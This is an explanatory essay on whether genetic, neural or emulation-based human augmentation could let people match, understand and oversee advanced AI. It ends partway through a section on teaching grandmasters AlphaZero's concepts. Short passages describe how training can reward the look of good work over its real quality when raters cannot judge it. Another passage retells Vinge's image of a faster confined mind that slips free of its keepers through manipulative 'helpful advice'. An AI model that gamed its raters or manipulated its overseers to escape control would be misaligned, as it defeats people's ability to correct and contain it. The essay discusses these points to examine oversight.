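# Would a Human Augmented to Match AI Understand Machines Better and Align with Them?

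## What it means to augment a human to match AI

Augmentation is any lasting increase in a person's ability to solve problems that depend on thinking. It might come from genetic changes, a brain implant, or a working software copy of the brain, and some writers also count outside tools such as computers. Proposals for augmentation are about as old as the field of artificial intelligence. In the past decade, several well-known technologists and AI safety researchers have begun to argue that people should raise their own abilities because AI systems may soon surpass them. Advocates of large augmentation, meaning a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points or more, call it human intelligence amplification (HIA).

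Would a person augmented to the level of an advanced AI understand such machines better and align with them? This can be divided into four questions: whether a human could match an AI at all, whether that person would understand it well enough to predict and explain what it does, whether they would align with it, and whether they would limit what AI systems do by competing with them or overseeing them.

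Answering yes to one of these questions tells us little about the next. A fraud investigator may understand a fraudster thoroughly and want only to convict him, and many people are loyal to institutions whose workings they could not describe. But how closely the person matches the AI does affect the other answers, since someone who gets only halfway to its level may understand the easier parts of what it does and miss the more important ones.

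### Three readings of "align"

"Aligning with machines" can mean that a person comes to share an AI's values, wanting for its own sake whatever the AI pursues. Value convergence means that two kinds of mind end up with the same final values in this way. The phrase can also mean that a person sides with the AI out of self-interest, as a supplier backs a large customer without sharing the customer's values. AI safety research usually uses the word in the opposite direction, with "AI alignment" meaning making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity want.

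Suppose an AI system's only final aim is to prove as many theorems as possible, and Ana, an augmented mathematician, works beside it. Ana might come to believe that only theorems are valuable for their own sake. She would then share the system's values, but she could still campaign to replace it because she thinks it is bad at proving theorems. Alternatively, she might find the theorems tedious and care mostly about her family, but lobby to get the system more computers because she owns shares in the company that runs it. She would then support the system without sharing its values. Or she might work out how to retrain the system to care about people, without changing her own values, and then leave to join a competitor. She and the system would then have similar aims, but only because the system changed.

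An argument that all intelligent minds eventually discover the same moral truths would be relevant to the Ana who fell in love with theorems, but not to the Ana with the shares, because her conduct depends on who pays her.

### Why a gap in ability makes alignment hard

The alignment problem is how to align systems more capable than people. Current models make this look easier than it is. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers as better or worse and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* says that RLHF works pretty well for the models of its day, but that it relies on human supervision, and humans cannot reliably supervise a system more capable than they are.

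A rating tracks quality only as far as the rater can tell good work from bad. A programmer can spot a bug in ten lines of code, but if he has to review a hundred thousand lines built on methods nobody has seen before, he ends up rating how the work looks. Training then rewards looking good, and when appearance and quality differ, the raters get no signal that anything went wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, reject the idea of having AI systems help with the supervising. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, describes their book's core claim as a prediction that whoever builds superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. On the book's website, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they object that researchers have no source of ground truth for training an AI to be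 good at alignment, and no way to check whether an alignment proposal written by an AI is safe. A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that engineers normally learn from failures, but the first serious failure with a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, may leave nobody in a position to try again. The solution therefore has to work "on the first critical try".

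The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that people could not keep such a system locked up. He imagined a person confined to a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. Vinge also doubted that built-in rules would help, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. His prisoner wants to get out, and a successfully aligned system might not. But the example shows how little the keepers could do if alignment had failed, even against a mind that surpassed theirs only in speed.

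All of this depends on how much more capable the system is than its supervisor. Limiting the system or augmenting the supervisor can close that gap. A more capable rater might catch the bug in the hundred thousand lines of code.

### Seventy years of the idea

The wish to raise human ability is older than the worry about alignment. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956) noted that IQ tests had found few people above 150 and nobody above 200, and concluded that intellect, like muscle, has limits. The Romans might have bred stronger slaves, he argued, but engines increased strength far more. A modern workman controls a thousand horsepower, though his own muscles supply only about a tenth of one. Ashby reasoned that amplifying intelligence by the same ratio would give a person an IQ of a million.

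Ashby's method treated problem-solving as selecting a right answer from a set of possible ones. A person can select something else to do the selecting. If he chooses between the two plumbers he knows, he makes a one-bit selection, and his secretary makes a 15.6-bit selection when she finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory. For a social problem, a person might specify fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year, and a machine would search until it found a stable organisation of society that met those conditions. The machine could find one that met all three but that everyone would hate to live in, which is a version of the alignment problem, although Ashby was not writing about alignment.

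In 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into preparing to think, through tasks such as finding information, converting figures and plotting graphs. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) therefore proposed coupling brains and computers "very tightly", with people setting goals and judging results while machines did the routine work. Licklider expected this partnership to be temporary, because machines alone would probably dominate thinking eventually, but he thought it might last 10, 15 or even 500 years.

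The engineer Douglas Engelbart took a wider view of what could be improved in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), the condensed version of that report, treats a trained person and their tools, language and methods as a single unit. Engelbart imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts. When rearranging text takes almost no effort, a writer with an ordinary brain can follow more complicated trains of thought, and may then adopt working procedures that were too burdensome before.

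By 1993 the goal had grown to superhuman intelligence, and Vinge argued that amplifying humans was probably an easier way to reach it than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems. He had also hoped to find it safer, but admitted that he had not. One of his reviewers remarked that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", and Vinge suspected that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one descended from predators.

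Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *The Merge* (2017) that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight, and he called a merger of humans and machines "probably our best-case scenario". The merger he described could involve electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot, a range too broad to identify a particular technology. He has used milder language more recently, and The Nation (2026) quotes his May 2026 statement that OpenAI wants to build tools "to augment and elevate people". Elon Musk has a specific device in mind. According to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, he presents the brain chips of his company Neuralink as a way for humans to keep pace with superintelligent AI that might go awry.

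Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) recommended augmentation for a different purpose, which was to produce smarter people who might be able to solve the alignment problem. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) reports that Yudkowsky regards human intelligence amplification as one of the main ways to avoid existential risk from AI, perhaps the main one, provided that something first delays human-level AI.

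### The routes

Embryo selection starts with in vitro fertilisation, which yields several embryos. A clinic reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and computes a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants that studies have linked to a trait such as test performance. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score, so they are selecting among children they could have had anyway. Germline editing goes further by changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or a very early embryo, so that the change spreads through the whole body and passes to descendants. Both methods produce an augmented baby, so it takes years to get an augmented adult.

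Gene editing in adults would avoid that wait. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* mentions it when discussing how to improve alignment researchers themselves. A modified virus or a tiny fatty particle would carry editing molecules into a person's brain cells and alter many genetic variants. The approach assumes that those variants still affect how an adult brain works. If they act mainly while the brain is forming, editing them in adulthood would be too late.

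A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, distinguish invasive devices, which need surgically implanted electrodes, from non-invasive ones, which record a coarser signal from outside the skull. Software interprets the recordings from both kinds, and paralysed people already use such devices to steer wheelchairs and operate tablets by thought. The hope for augmentation is that a BCI would let a brain use a computer's memory and processing, or an AI, as if these were its own faculties. Erler and Müller find it much less clear how this would work. Vinge suspected that a fast connection would have to be in place while the brain was still developing, and proposed trying it on animal embryos. Mint reports that, for a similar reason, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence programme, wants to put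 off having children until such implants can make use of their developing brains.

Brain emulation would replace the biological brain with software. Technicians would scan a brain in enough detail to map its neurons and their connections, turn the scan into a computer model and run it. If the model captured everything that matters, it would think and behave as the original person did. Its operators could also speed it up, pause it or copy it.

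External tools, including AI assistants, don't change the body. Erler and Müller point out that a calculator does arithmetic for people without improving their own ability to do it. They use "enhancement" only for changes in how the person functions, and "intellectual augmentation" for a broader class that also includes tools. AI advisers in this class can differ in how much of the thinking they do. One proposed moral adviser would work out what a user's stated values imply and recommend an action, while another would ask the user Socratic questions and leave the thinking to them.

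Ashby discussed a similar dispute about cranes in his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The designer knows that coal does the lifting and the crane adds nothing to the driver's strength, but for people who need a ship loaded, the amplification is real. Ashby thought both views were right, and both are right about AI assistants too, as long as the aim is to get a job done. The comparison works less well when the aim is for a human to understand an AI, because the assistant may do the understanding and give the human only a conclusion.

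### What would count as a match

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superior intellect. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group. Software could form one by copying itself. A quality superintelligence thinks better, roughly as humans think better than other animals do. Vinge had earlier drawn a similar line between faster and better minds. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach one human insight, even after a thousand years' worth of dog thought.

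Genetic methods are meant to improve the quality of thought, while emulation most directly offers speed and copies. Emulation would improve quality only if someone learned how to improve the model. A person whose genes made them equal to an AI in quality of thought might still face a hundred thousand copies of it, each working a hundred times faster.

An AI also has no single level for a person to match, because its abilities are uneven. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else, and AlphaZero later surpassed people at chess, shogi and Go but could not discuss any of them. Later systems are far more general, but a system can still be well ahead of people at one task and behind them at another. In 1960, Licklider similarly described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" that are nonetheless flexible, and computers as fast, accurate and single-minded. Which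 abilities a person must match, and how closely, therefore depends on the purpose. Following the reasoning behind a single plan mostly requires quality of thought, whereas watching over a hundred thousand fast copies of an AI also requires speed and enough overseers.

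## Whether augmentation could bring a human level with AI

Embryo selection is the only route to a better brain that parents can already buy. Its benefit is also the easiest to estimate, and the estimates are small.

### The best of ten embryos

Suppose a couple has ten embryos and implants the one with the highest polygenic score for intelligence. The child's expected advantage over a randomly chosen sibling depends on three quantities. Selection intensity is how far the top embryo typically stands above the average one, in standard deviations (SDs), the usual unit of spread. For the best of ten it is 1.54. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and IQ, which is the square root of the share of IQ variance that the score explains. The spread of IQ in the population is 15 points per SD. Siblings draw on the same two parents, however, so only half of the score's variance appears among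 them, and the formula has to divide by the square root of two:

expected gain = selection intensity × accuracy × 15 ÷ √2

A score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ has a correlation with it of about 0.35. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would therefore raise expected IQ by 1.54 × 0.35 × 15 ÷ 1.41, or about 5.7 points. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the score predicts IQ as well between siblings as between strangers and that the chosen embryo becomes a baby.

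Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, checked a closely related formula against simulated families. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests to form 500 imaginary couples, then simulated ten offspring for each. Their polygenic score explained only 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ, and choosing the top scorer of the ten gained about three IQ points on average. With five embryos, the typical yield of an IVF cycle, the gain fell to about 2.5 points.

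Any one couple also can't count on getting the average gain. In one of the paper's examples, using a more predictive score than the team's own raises the expected IQ of a child of average parents from 100 to 106, but the child's IQ could still plausibly be anywhere from 88 to 125, with about a one-in-four chance of being below the population average. The team also looked at 28 real families with many grown-up children. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them, and scores predict height far better than they predict IQ.

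Real clinics would do worse than the simulation. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, written by the group behind the study, gives four reasons: older mothers produce fewer viable embryos, some promising embryos never lead to a birth, the scores work considerably worse in people without European ancestry, and parents who also select for health give up some of the gain in IQ. Branwen (2016), in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, modelled the losses at each stage of IVF for two real groups of patients, and the expected gains shrank to 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points.

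Scores have improved since then. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) reports scores that explain up to 11 per cent of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. One company that sells embryo screening claims about 16 per cent on a short reasoning test and, after correcting for the test's unreliability, a correlation of about 0.45 with underlying ability among siblings. That correlation would mean a gain of about seven points from ten embryos under the formula. The company has kept secret how it built its score, so outsiders can't verify its prediction figures.

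A geneticist's essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, puts the upper limit on the gain from embryo selection at about six IQ points. It uses an estimate from a large sibling study that common genetic variants explain at most 14 per cent of IQ differences within families, and simulates 100,000 families choosing from ten embryos. The company's sibling correlation, before the correction for unreliability, is 0.36, or about 13 per cent of the variance, which is just under the essay's ceiling. Most of the disagreement is therefore over whether to count gains in test scores or gains in the ability that the tests measure imperfectly. The gain is small either way, since one person's score typically changes by eight points between two tests a month apart, according to the essay.

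Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, had reached larger estimates by assuming that the score would capture all the relevant genetic differences among siblings, with an assumed SD of 7.5 points. Even so, they expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. The table compares their assumption with the 12 per cent score.

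| Embryos | Selection intensity | Gain with a 12% score | Gain with an ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 11.9 | 24.3 |

Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, because each further step into the tail of a bell curve takes many more embryos than the last. Karavani and colleagues' simpler approximation gives a factor of 1.7. So even a thousand embryos and an ideal score would not produce the 30-point gain that advocates start to call human intelligence amplification.

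### Selecting harder

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the former alignment researcher who blogs as tsvibt, thinks a gain of 50 IQ points is within reach using scores no better than those above. His argument in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* depends on much stronger selection. Picking the best of ten siblings raises the child's score by about 1.1 SDs. A predictor that explains slightly over a ninth of the variance in IQ has a correlation with IQ of a little over a third, so if a laboratory could build a genome whose score was 10 SDs above average, the expected gain would be about 3.3 SDs, or 50 points.

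A laboratory would have to assemble that genome, because nobody could find it by searching through embryos. Benson-Tilsen describes several ways to try. In iterated meiotic selection, technicians would induce meiosis, the division that makes eggs and sperm and reshuffles a person's chromosomes, in cultured cells. They would keep the cells with the best scores, combine them and repeat. In chromosome selection, they would pick the best copy of each chromosome from one or more donors and bring the copies together in a single cell. They might instead make many edits to the DNA of stem cells. Benson-Tilsen estimates that if meiosis in cultured cells became routine, iterated meiotic selection could deliver more than 10 SDs of selection in a few months for very roughly $100,000.

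Most of the necessary laboratory steps don't exist yet. His longer survey, *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, notes that every selection method beyond the simple kind requires a step that nobody yet knows how to do, such as growing eggs or sperm from other cells, running human meiosis in a dish, or moving whole chromosomes intact between cells. Moving chromosomes is now closer to working, though the research is still far from producing a baby. In *High fidelity human chromosome transfer and elimination*, Petris and colleagues (2025) moved a human chromosome into "assembly" cells, where they could engineer it, and then used it to replace the matching chromosome in other human cells with little genetic damage.

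Benson-Tilsen regards a different step as the main bottleneck, giving cells the right chemical marks. These marks determine which genes are active, and an egg or embryo needs a particular pattern of them to develop normally. A stem cell has the wrong pattern, however good its genome. Biologists don't fully understand the right pattern and have no reliable way to impose it. Editing already works far better than the exotic forms of selection, but heavily edited cells would have the same problem.

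The 50-point estimate is also uncertain. It assumes that the effects of thousands of variants simply add up, even in genomes far outside the range of the people on whom researchers trained the score. Some of the variants may only be markers of a favourable family background. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that such errors would shrink the gain in proportion, so a predictor with half the causal accuracy would give 25 points. He also says that he isn't a biologist and that his simulations use an abstract model rather than real DNA sequences. His comparison between methods holds up best. Ten times as much selection gives about ten times the gain if the score keeps working, and embryo selection can't provide that much selection.

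A gain of 50 IQ points would take a child of average parents to about 150, a level that roughly one person in 2,000 already reaches. Benson-Tilsen wants many people at 7 standard deviations above the mean, about one in a trillion on a bell curve, because he thinks that safely handling the creation of advanced AI requires solving philosophical problems beyond anyone now alive. Children of unusually able parents would start higher, and stronger selection might add more. But nobody has met a person 7 standard deviations above the mean, and IQ tests rank people against one another, so they give little idea of what such a person could do.

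### Algernon's law

If a few genetic changes could make people much cleverer, we would expect evolution to have made them already. Writers on enhancement call this worry Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story whose surgically raised intelligence does not last. In Benson-Tilsen's version, any change to the brain that evolution could have made but didn't must have been neutral or harmful for reproduction. If, all else being equal, intelligence helped our ancestors reproduce, a change that raises it must either have a drawback or be one that evolution could not have made.

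This is a good reason to doubt that a pill could double someone's memory with no drawbacks. It is a weaker objection to the genetic routes. Harmful mutations keep arising, and natural selection removes them only slowly, so a laboratory that selected much more strongly could remove more of them. Some drawbacks also no longer matter. A forager whose brain burned an extra 200 calories a day might have starved, but a person today could eat more. And people may accept trade-offs that natural selection would work against, such as having fewer children in return for greater mathematical ability.

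Some trade-offs for higher intelligence would still be bad. Carmi Lab points out that the genetic tendency towards higher IQ is correlated with risks of anorexia and autism, and nobody knows what other effects a genome 10 standard deviations above the mean might have. Machines avoid many biological constraints. An AI developer who wants a larger network can buy more chips and electricity, while a human brain has to fit in a skull, grow from one cell and keep the person alive as it develops.

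Editing the brains of adults would face legal and practical obstacles. It would come too late for genes that act while the brain is forming. The editing molecules also wouldn't reach every cell, and they sometimes damage the DNA they do reach. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the method is a gain of 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. He doesn't offer that as a forecast, and no one has shown any such gain in a person.

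### Wires into the brain

An implant doesn't require waiting for a child to grow up, but so far implants have helped people operate machines rather than think better. In January 2024 Neuralink placed its first device, with 1,024 electrodes, in the brain of Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders. That spring the company reported that he had reached 8.0 bits per second when steering a cursor to targets on a grid, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Its engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. By January 2026 Neuralink counted 21 trial participants. A device that nearly equals a mouse is very valuable to someone who can't move his hands, but for someone who can, it offers no improvement on a mouse and requires brain surgery.

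In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), Willett and colleagues used a speech implant to decode the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words per minute. This was several times faster than earlier devices but still less than half the pace of ordinary conversation.

More electrodes may not raise the speed much if Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister are right. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimated how much information people's deliberate behaviour carries. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Other tasks, from solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded to playing video games professionally, had rates of the same order of magnitude, around 10 bits per second, although the senses take in about a billion. On this view, thought itself limits the rate, and a person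 with a perfect implant could still send only about 10 bits per second.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that Zheng and Meister's estimate leaves out most of what brains do. Keeping balance on rough ground or controlling dozens of muscles while reaching for a cup takes a great deal of information that a count of keystrokes doesn't capture. That seems right, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to follow an AI's reasoning, because doing so is the kind of slow, deliberate work that Zheng and Meister measured.

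Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* that screens can already send the internet's contents into the brain, and that the visual system is very good at absorbing words from them. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to a person's existing beliefs, memories and skills, rather than just deposit data in the cortex. Scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores beliefs, memories or skills.

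Benson-Tilsen has a similar objection to connecting brains to computers, which is that nobody knows how to write software whose outputs would be useful to neurons. He has more hope for connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, because neurons can already use one another's signals. Half of the human brain is long-distance wiring, compared with about a tenth in rodents, which suggests that fast links between distant regions matter for thinking. Artificial links might therefore add some ability. But by his estimate, present implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and a large effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Present electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, which rules out simply adding more. Linking two people's brains might need far fewer connections, but he isn't sure it would make either person better at hard problems than a good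 conversation would.

When Merge Labs, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, announced itself in January 2026, it said it wanted to reach neurons with molecules instead of electrodes and carry signals by methods such as ultrasound, without placing implants in brain tissue. If that worked, it could deal with the damage and perhaps with the number of connections, but researchers would still have to work out what to send.

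### Copying the brain

Emulation is the route that could let a human run at an AI's speed and be copied like one, but it is the furthest from working. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project released a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

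A wiring diagram is also not enough to produce a working brain. Biologists published the nearly complete wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, and they still can't run a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. Shiu and colleagues (2024) had more success with part of the fly's behaviour. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, they turned the fly's wiring into a simple simulation that correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. But their model didn't learn, and it left out many of the chemical signals that change how a real brain responds over time.

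Benson-Tilsen's main worry about the science is those slower changes. He writes that researchers partly understand what happens in a neuron within a second but know little about processes that take more than about five seconds, and that thinking depends on these slower processes. Without them, a simulation could reproduce a person's reflexes but be unable to change its mind. He also warns that a half-finished emulation might teach AI developers how to build a better AI, which would make it harder for humans to catch up.

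### A person and a machine working together

A person may not need to equal the machine if the two can work as a unit, with AI systems doing most of the thinking and the person contributing judgement where it matters. But the time the person takes to make decisions limits how fast the two can work together. Suppose that a project takes a person 100 days, and that 10 of those days are spent on decisions that the person has to make alone and in sequence, each depending on the work before it. If an AI does the other 90 days' work a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days. Even with an infinitely fast AI it would take 10, so the partnership can never complete this project more than ten times as fast as the unaided person.

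Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If the human supplies a fraction *f* of the serial work at human speed, the whole can go at most 1/*f* times faster, a limit that does not apply to a rival system with no human in the loop. Preparation filled 85 per cent of Licklider's thinking time, so a machine that did it instantly would have made him at most 6.7 times more productive.

This limit would be higher if several people made independent decisions at the same time, or if the human stepped in only at rare, important points. Cutting the human's share to 1 per cent raises the limit on the speed-up to a hundredfold. But the machine then takes 99 per cent of the steps, and a person who sees so few of them may not know which ones mattered. Augmentation would help if it made the human part faster. Someone who made the same decisions twice as quickly would double the limit, which is useful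 but small compared with a machine that could speed up a thousandfold.

The limit concerns speed, but mixed teams also have a discouraging record on quality when the person is the weaker partner. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The combinations beat people alone by a good margin, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI tended to improve results on tasks where people were better, while adding a person tended to worsen them where the AI was better. Teams did worse than the better partner mostly in tasks that called for a decision, such as spotting fake reviews, and did better when the task was to create something.

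Most of those experiments used AI systems older than today's chatbots. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested GPT-4 and found a similar pattern. Fifty doctors worked through difficult cases, and half of the doctors had the model's help. The median score was 76 per cent with it and 74 without it. The model by itself scored well above both groups, and the doctors who had its help often didn't use its better answers.

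None of these people was augmented, and someone who could tell when the AI was wrong would make a more useful partner, which is a reason to expect some benefit from augmentation. But to improve on an AI's decisions, the human has to know something that the AI doesn't, or at least recognise its mistakes, and that gets harder as the AI improves.

### Twenty years to grow up

AI keeps improving, so any comparison with it can go out of date. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this improvement by "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. METR's May 2026 update put a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

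A child conceived today would need around twenty years to start doing serious research. Even if AI progress slowed so drastically that the horizon doubled only once every two years, it would double ten times by the child's twentieth birthday, from 16 hours to about 16,000, or eight years of full-time work. This extrapolation is crude, since METR's tasks are mostly in software and the trend may not continue. But AI would have to nearly stop improving for the child to start research alongside the same systems that existed at its birth.

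Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point by comparing an augmented human to a cyborg horse. In principle, someone could build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car. But nobody using the technology of 1908 could have built one to compete with the Model T, even with a twenty-year head start, because making a horse faster is much harder than making a car. They think augmenting humans to compete with AI is likewise harder than building AI, because developers can redesign an AI from the ground up, while anyone improving a human has to work around an existing body that isn't well understood. They also suspect that partial discoveries about how the brain stores knowledge would help AI researchers before they helped patients.

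The horse doesn't count against their hope for augmentation, which is that smarter people might solve the alignment problem. That hope does depend on timing, and Benson-Tilsen argues that we probably have time. He doubts that researchers already have the ideas they need for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human intellectual ability. He argues that current systems owe much of their skill to copying what people have written, so their rapid progress may not show how close they are to producing new ideas. He concedes that if AGI arrives within 15 years, genetic methods will be almost useless against its risks.

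The strength of this reply depends on how likely AGI is to arrive late. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, there is a 28 per cent chance that it will still not exist in 25 years. If an augmentation method were ready five years from now, the first children born using it would be twenty by then. At 10 per cent a year, the chance falls to 7 per cent. An enforced halt to AI development would make a late arrival more likely. Benson-Tilsen takes even the small chances seriously because the stakes are so high and so few people work on augmentation, and that may be reason enough for a donor to fund it.

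If superintelligence arrived late, augmented people would have time to think before it existed, but they would not be its equals once it did. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone whose implant lets her download experiences and run ten computers at once with her mind. An AI could do the same ten thousand times faster, with a million computers.

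## Whether a more capable human would understand machines better

Suppose augmentation works after all, and Ana, the mathematician, becomes as capable as the AI system she works beside. She might then understand it, but people use "understanding" to mean at least three things, and extra ability helps with some much more than with others.

### Three kinds of understanding

Predictive understanding of a system means being able to tell in advance what it will do. Mechanistic understanding means being able to explain how the system's parts produce its behaviour. Understanding from the inside means grasping the system's point of view, including what its experiences are like, if it has any.

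Someone can be able to predict a thing, explain it or know how it feels without being able to do all three. A harbour master with a tide table can predict next Tuesday's high water without knowing that the Moon causes tides. A seismologist can explain how a fault slips but can't name the day of the next earthquake. A retired actor may know exactly how a young colleague's stage fright feels without knowing what is happening in her nervous system or whether she will walk on stage tonight.

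The argument that augmentation would bring understanding goes roughly like this:

1. Understanding a mind takes ability comparable to that mind's.
2. Augmentation would give a person ability comparable to an advanced AI's.
3. So an augmented person would understand advanced AI.

This argument is invalid as it stands. Premise 1 is that understanding requires comparable ability, but comparable ability may not be enough. Surgeons need steady hands, but most people with steady hands can't remove an appendix. The argument also needs the premise that comparable ability is sufficient. If comparable ability isn't required at all, there is less reason to augment anyone, because ordinary people with good tools could understand the machines too.

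The problems with embryo selection, implants and emulation already make premise 2 doubtful, but the rest of the argument is worth testing even if we grant premise 2.

### Simple systems that people still don't understand

Being as capable as a machine would not guarantee understanding it, because people can struggle to understand even systems far simpler than themselves. Biologists mapped the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* decades ago, but they still can't reliably predict what a particular worm will do next.

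One reason is that the wiring leaves a lot out. Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to switch on the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded which others responded. The responses often differed from those expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't directly connected to. Simulations have improved. A 2024 model joined 136 simulated neurons to a simulated body and reproduced the worm's zigzag crawl towards food. But that is only one of the worm's many behaviours, and biologists understand its mechanism only partly at best.

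A defender of the argument can fairly reply that biologists lack measurements here, and that cleverness can't replace missing data. This makes the worm a poor guide to AI. Unlike biologists studying a worm, the developers of an AI system can record every number inside it, run it again on exactly the same input and change one part at a time.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip behind several early home computers and game consoles. The data were complete, since Jonas and Kording could observe all 3,510 transistors while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. When they disabled the transistors one at a time, some stopped only one of the games. Those transistors did some small general job that only that game happened to depend on, but a neuroscientist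 who saw the same result in a brain might conclude that the disabled part was specific to one behavior. Other methods also picked out patterns in the data, but none revealed how the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

Jonas and Kording already knew how the chip worked, so the fault lay in the methods, and a much cleverer person might have invented better ones. But engineers of ordinary intelligence understand the 6502 because they have the right concepts, such as registers, adders and clock cycles. Ability and complete data weren't enough without those concepts.

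Understanding a machine from the inside depends even less on ability. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel noted that bats find their way by sonar, a sense unlike any of ours. He argued that imagining himself hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in his mouth would show him only what it would be like for him to behave like a bat. A more intelligent philosopher would be no closer to knowing what sonar is like for a bat. An emulated person might understand some AI systems better than a biological genius could, because her situation would be more like theirs. She would know first-hand about being paused, copied and run at a hundred times normal speed.

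### Predicting a stronger player

There is a good argument that one kind of understanding, being able to predict everything a machine will do, requires ability comparable to the machine's. If Ana could always predict the next move of AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that plays chess far better than any human, she could play as well as AlphaZero by making the moves she predicted. So if she plays worse than AlphaZero, she can't predict all its moves.

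Even a beginner can predict that AlphaZero will beat her without foreseeing a single move, because she knows that it plays to win and plays well. For many purposes, the outcome is what people need to know. But this kind of prediction depends on knowing the system's goal, which in chess is public. Knowing that an AI system usually achieves its goals is little help to someone who doesn't know what they are.

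Checking an answer can also take much less ability than finding it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. Finding those factors had reportedly taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm the result.

Few of the answers people want from advanced AI are as easy to check as Cole's factors. No short calculation would settle whether an economic plan is wise or a large program is free of hidden flaws, which is one reason overseeing a stronger system is hard. Cole's audience could be certain that his answer was correct, but they learned nothing about how he found it and needed no mechanistic understanding of his mind.

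### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The best direct evidence on whether people can learn to understand a system that outperforms them comes from chess. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and humans don't, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

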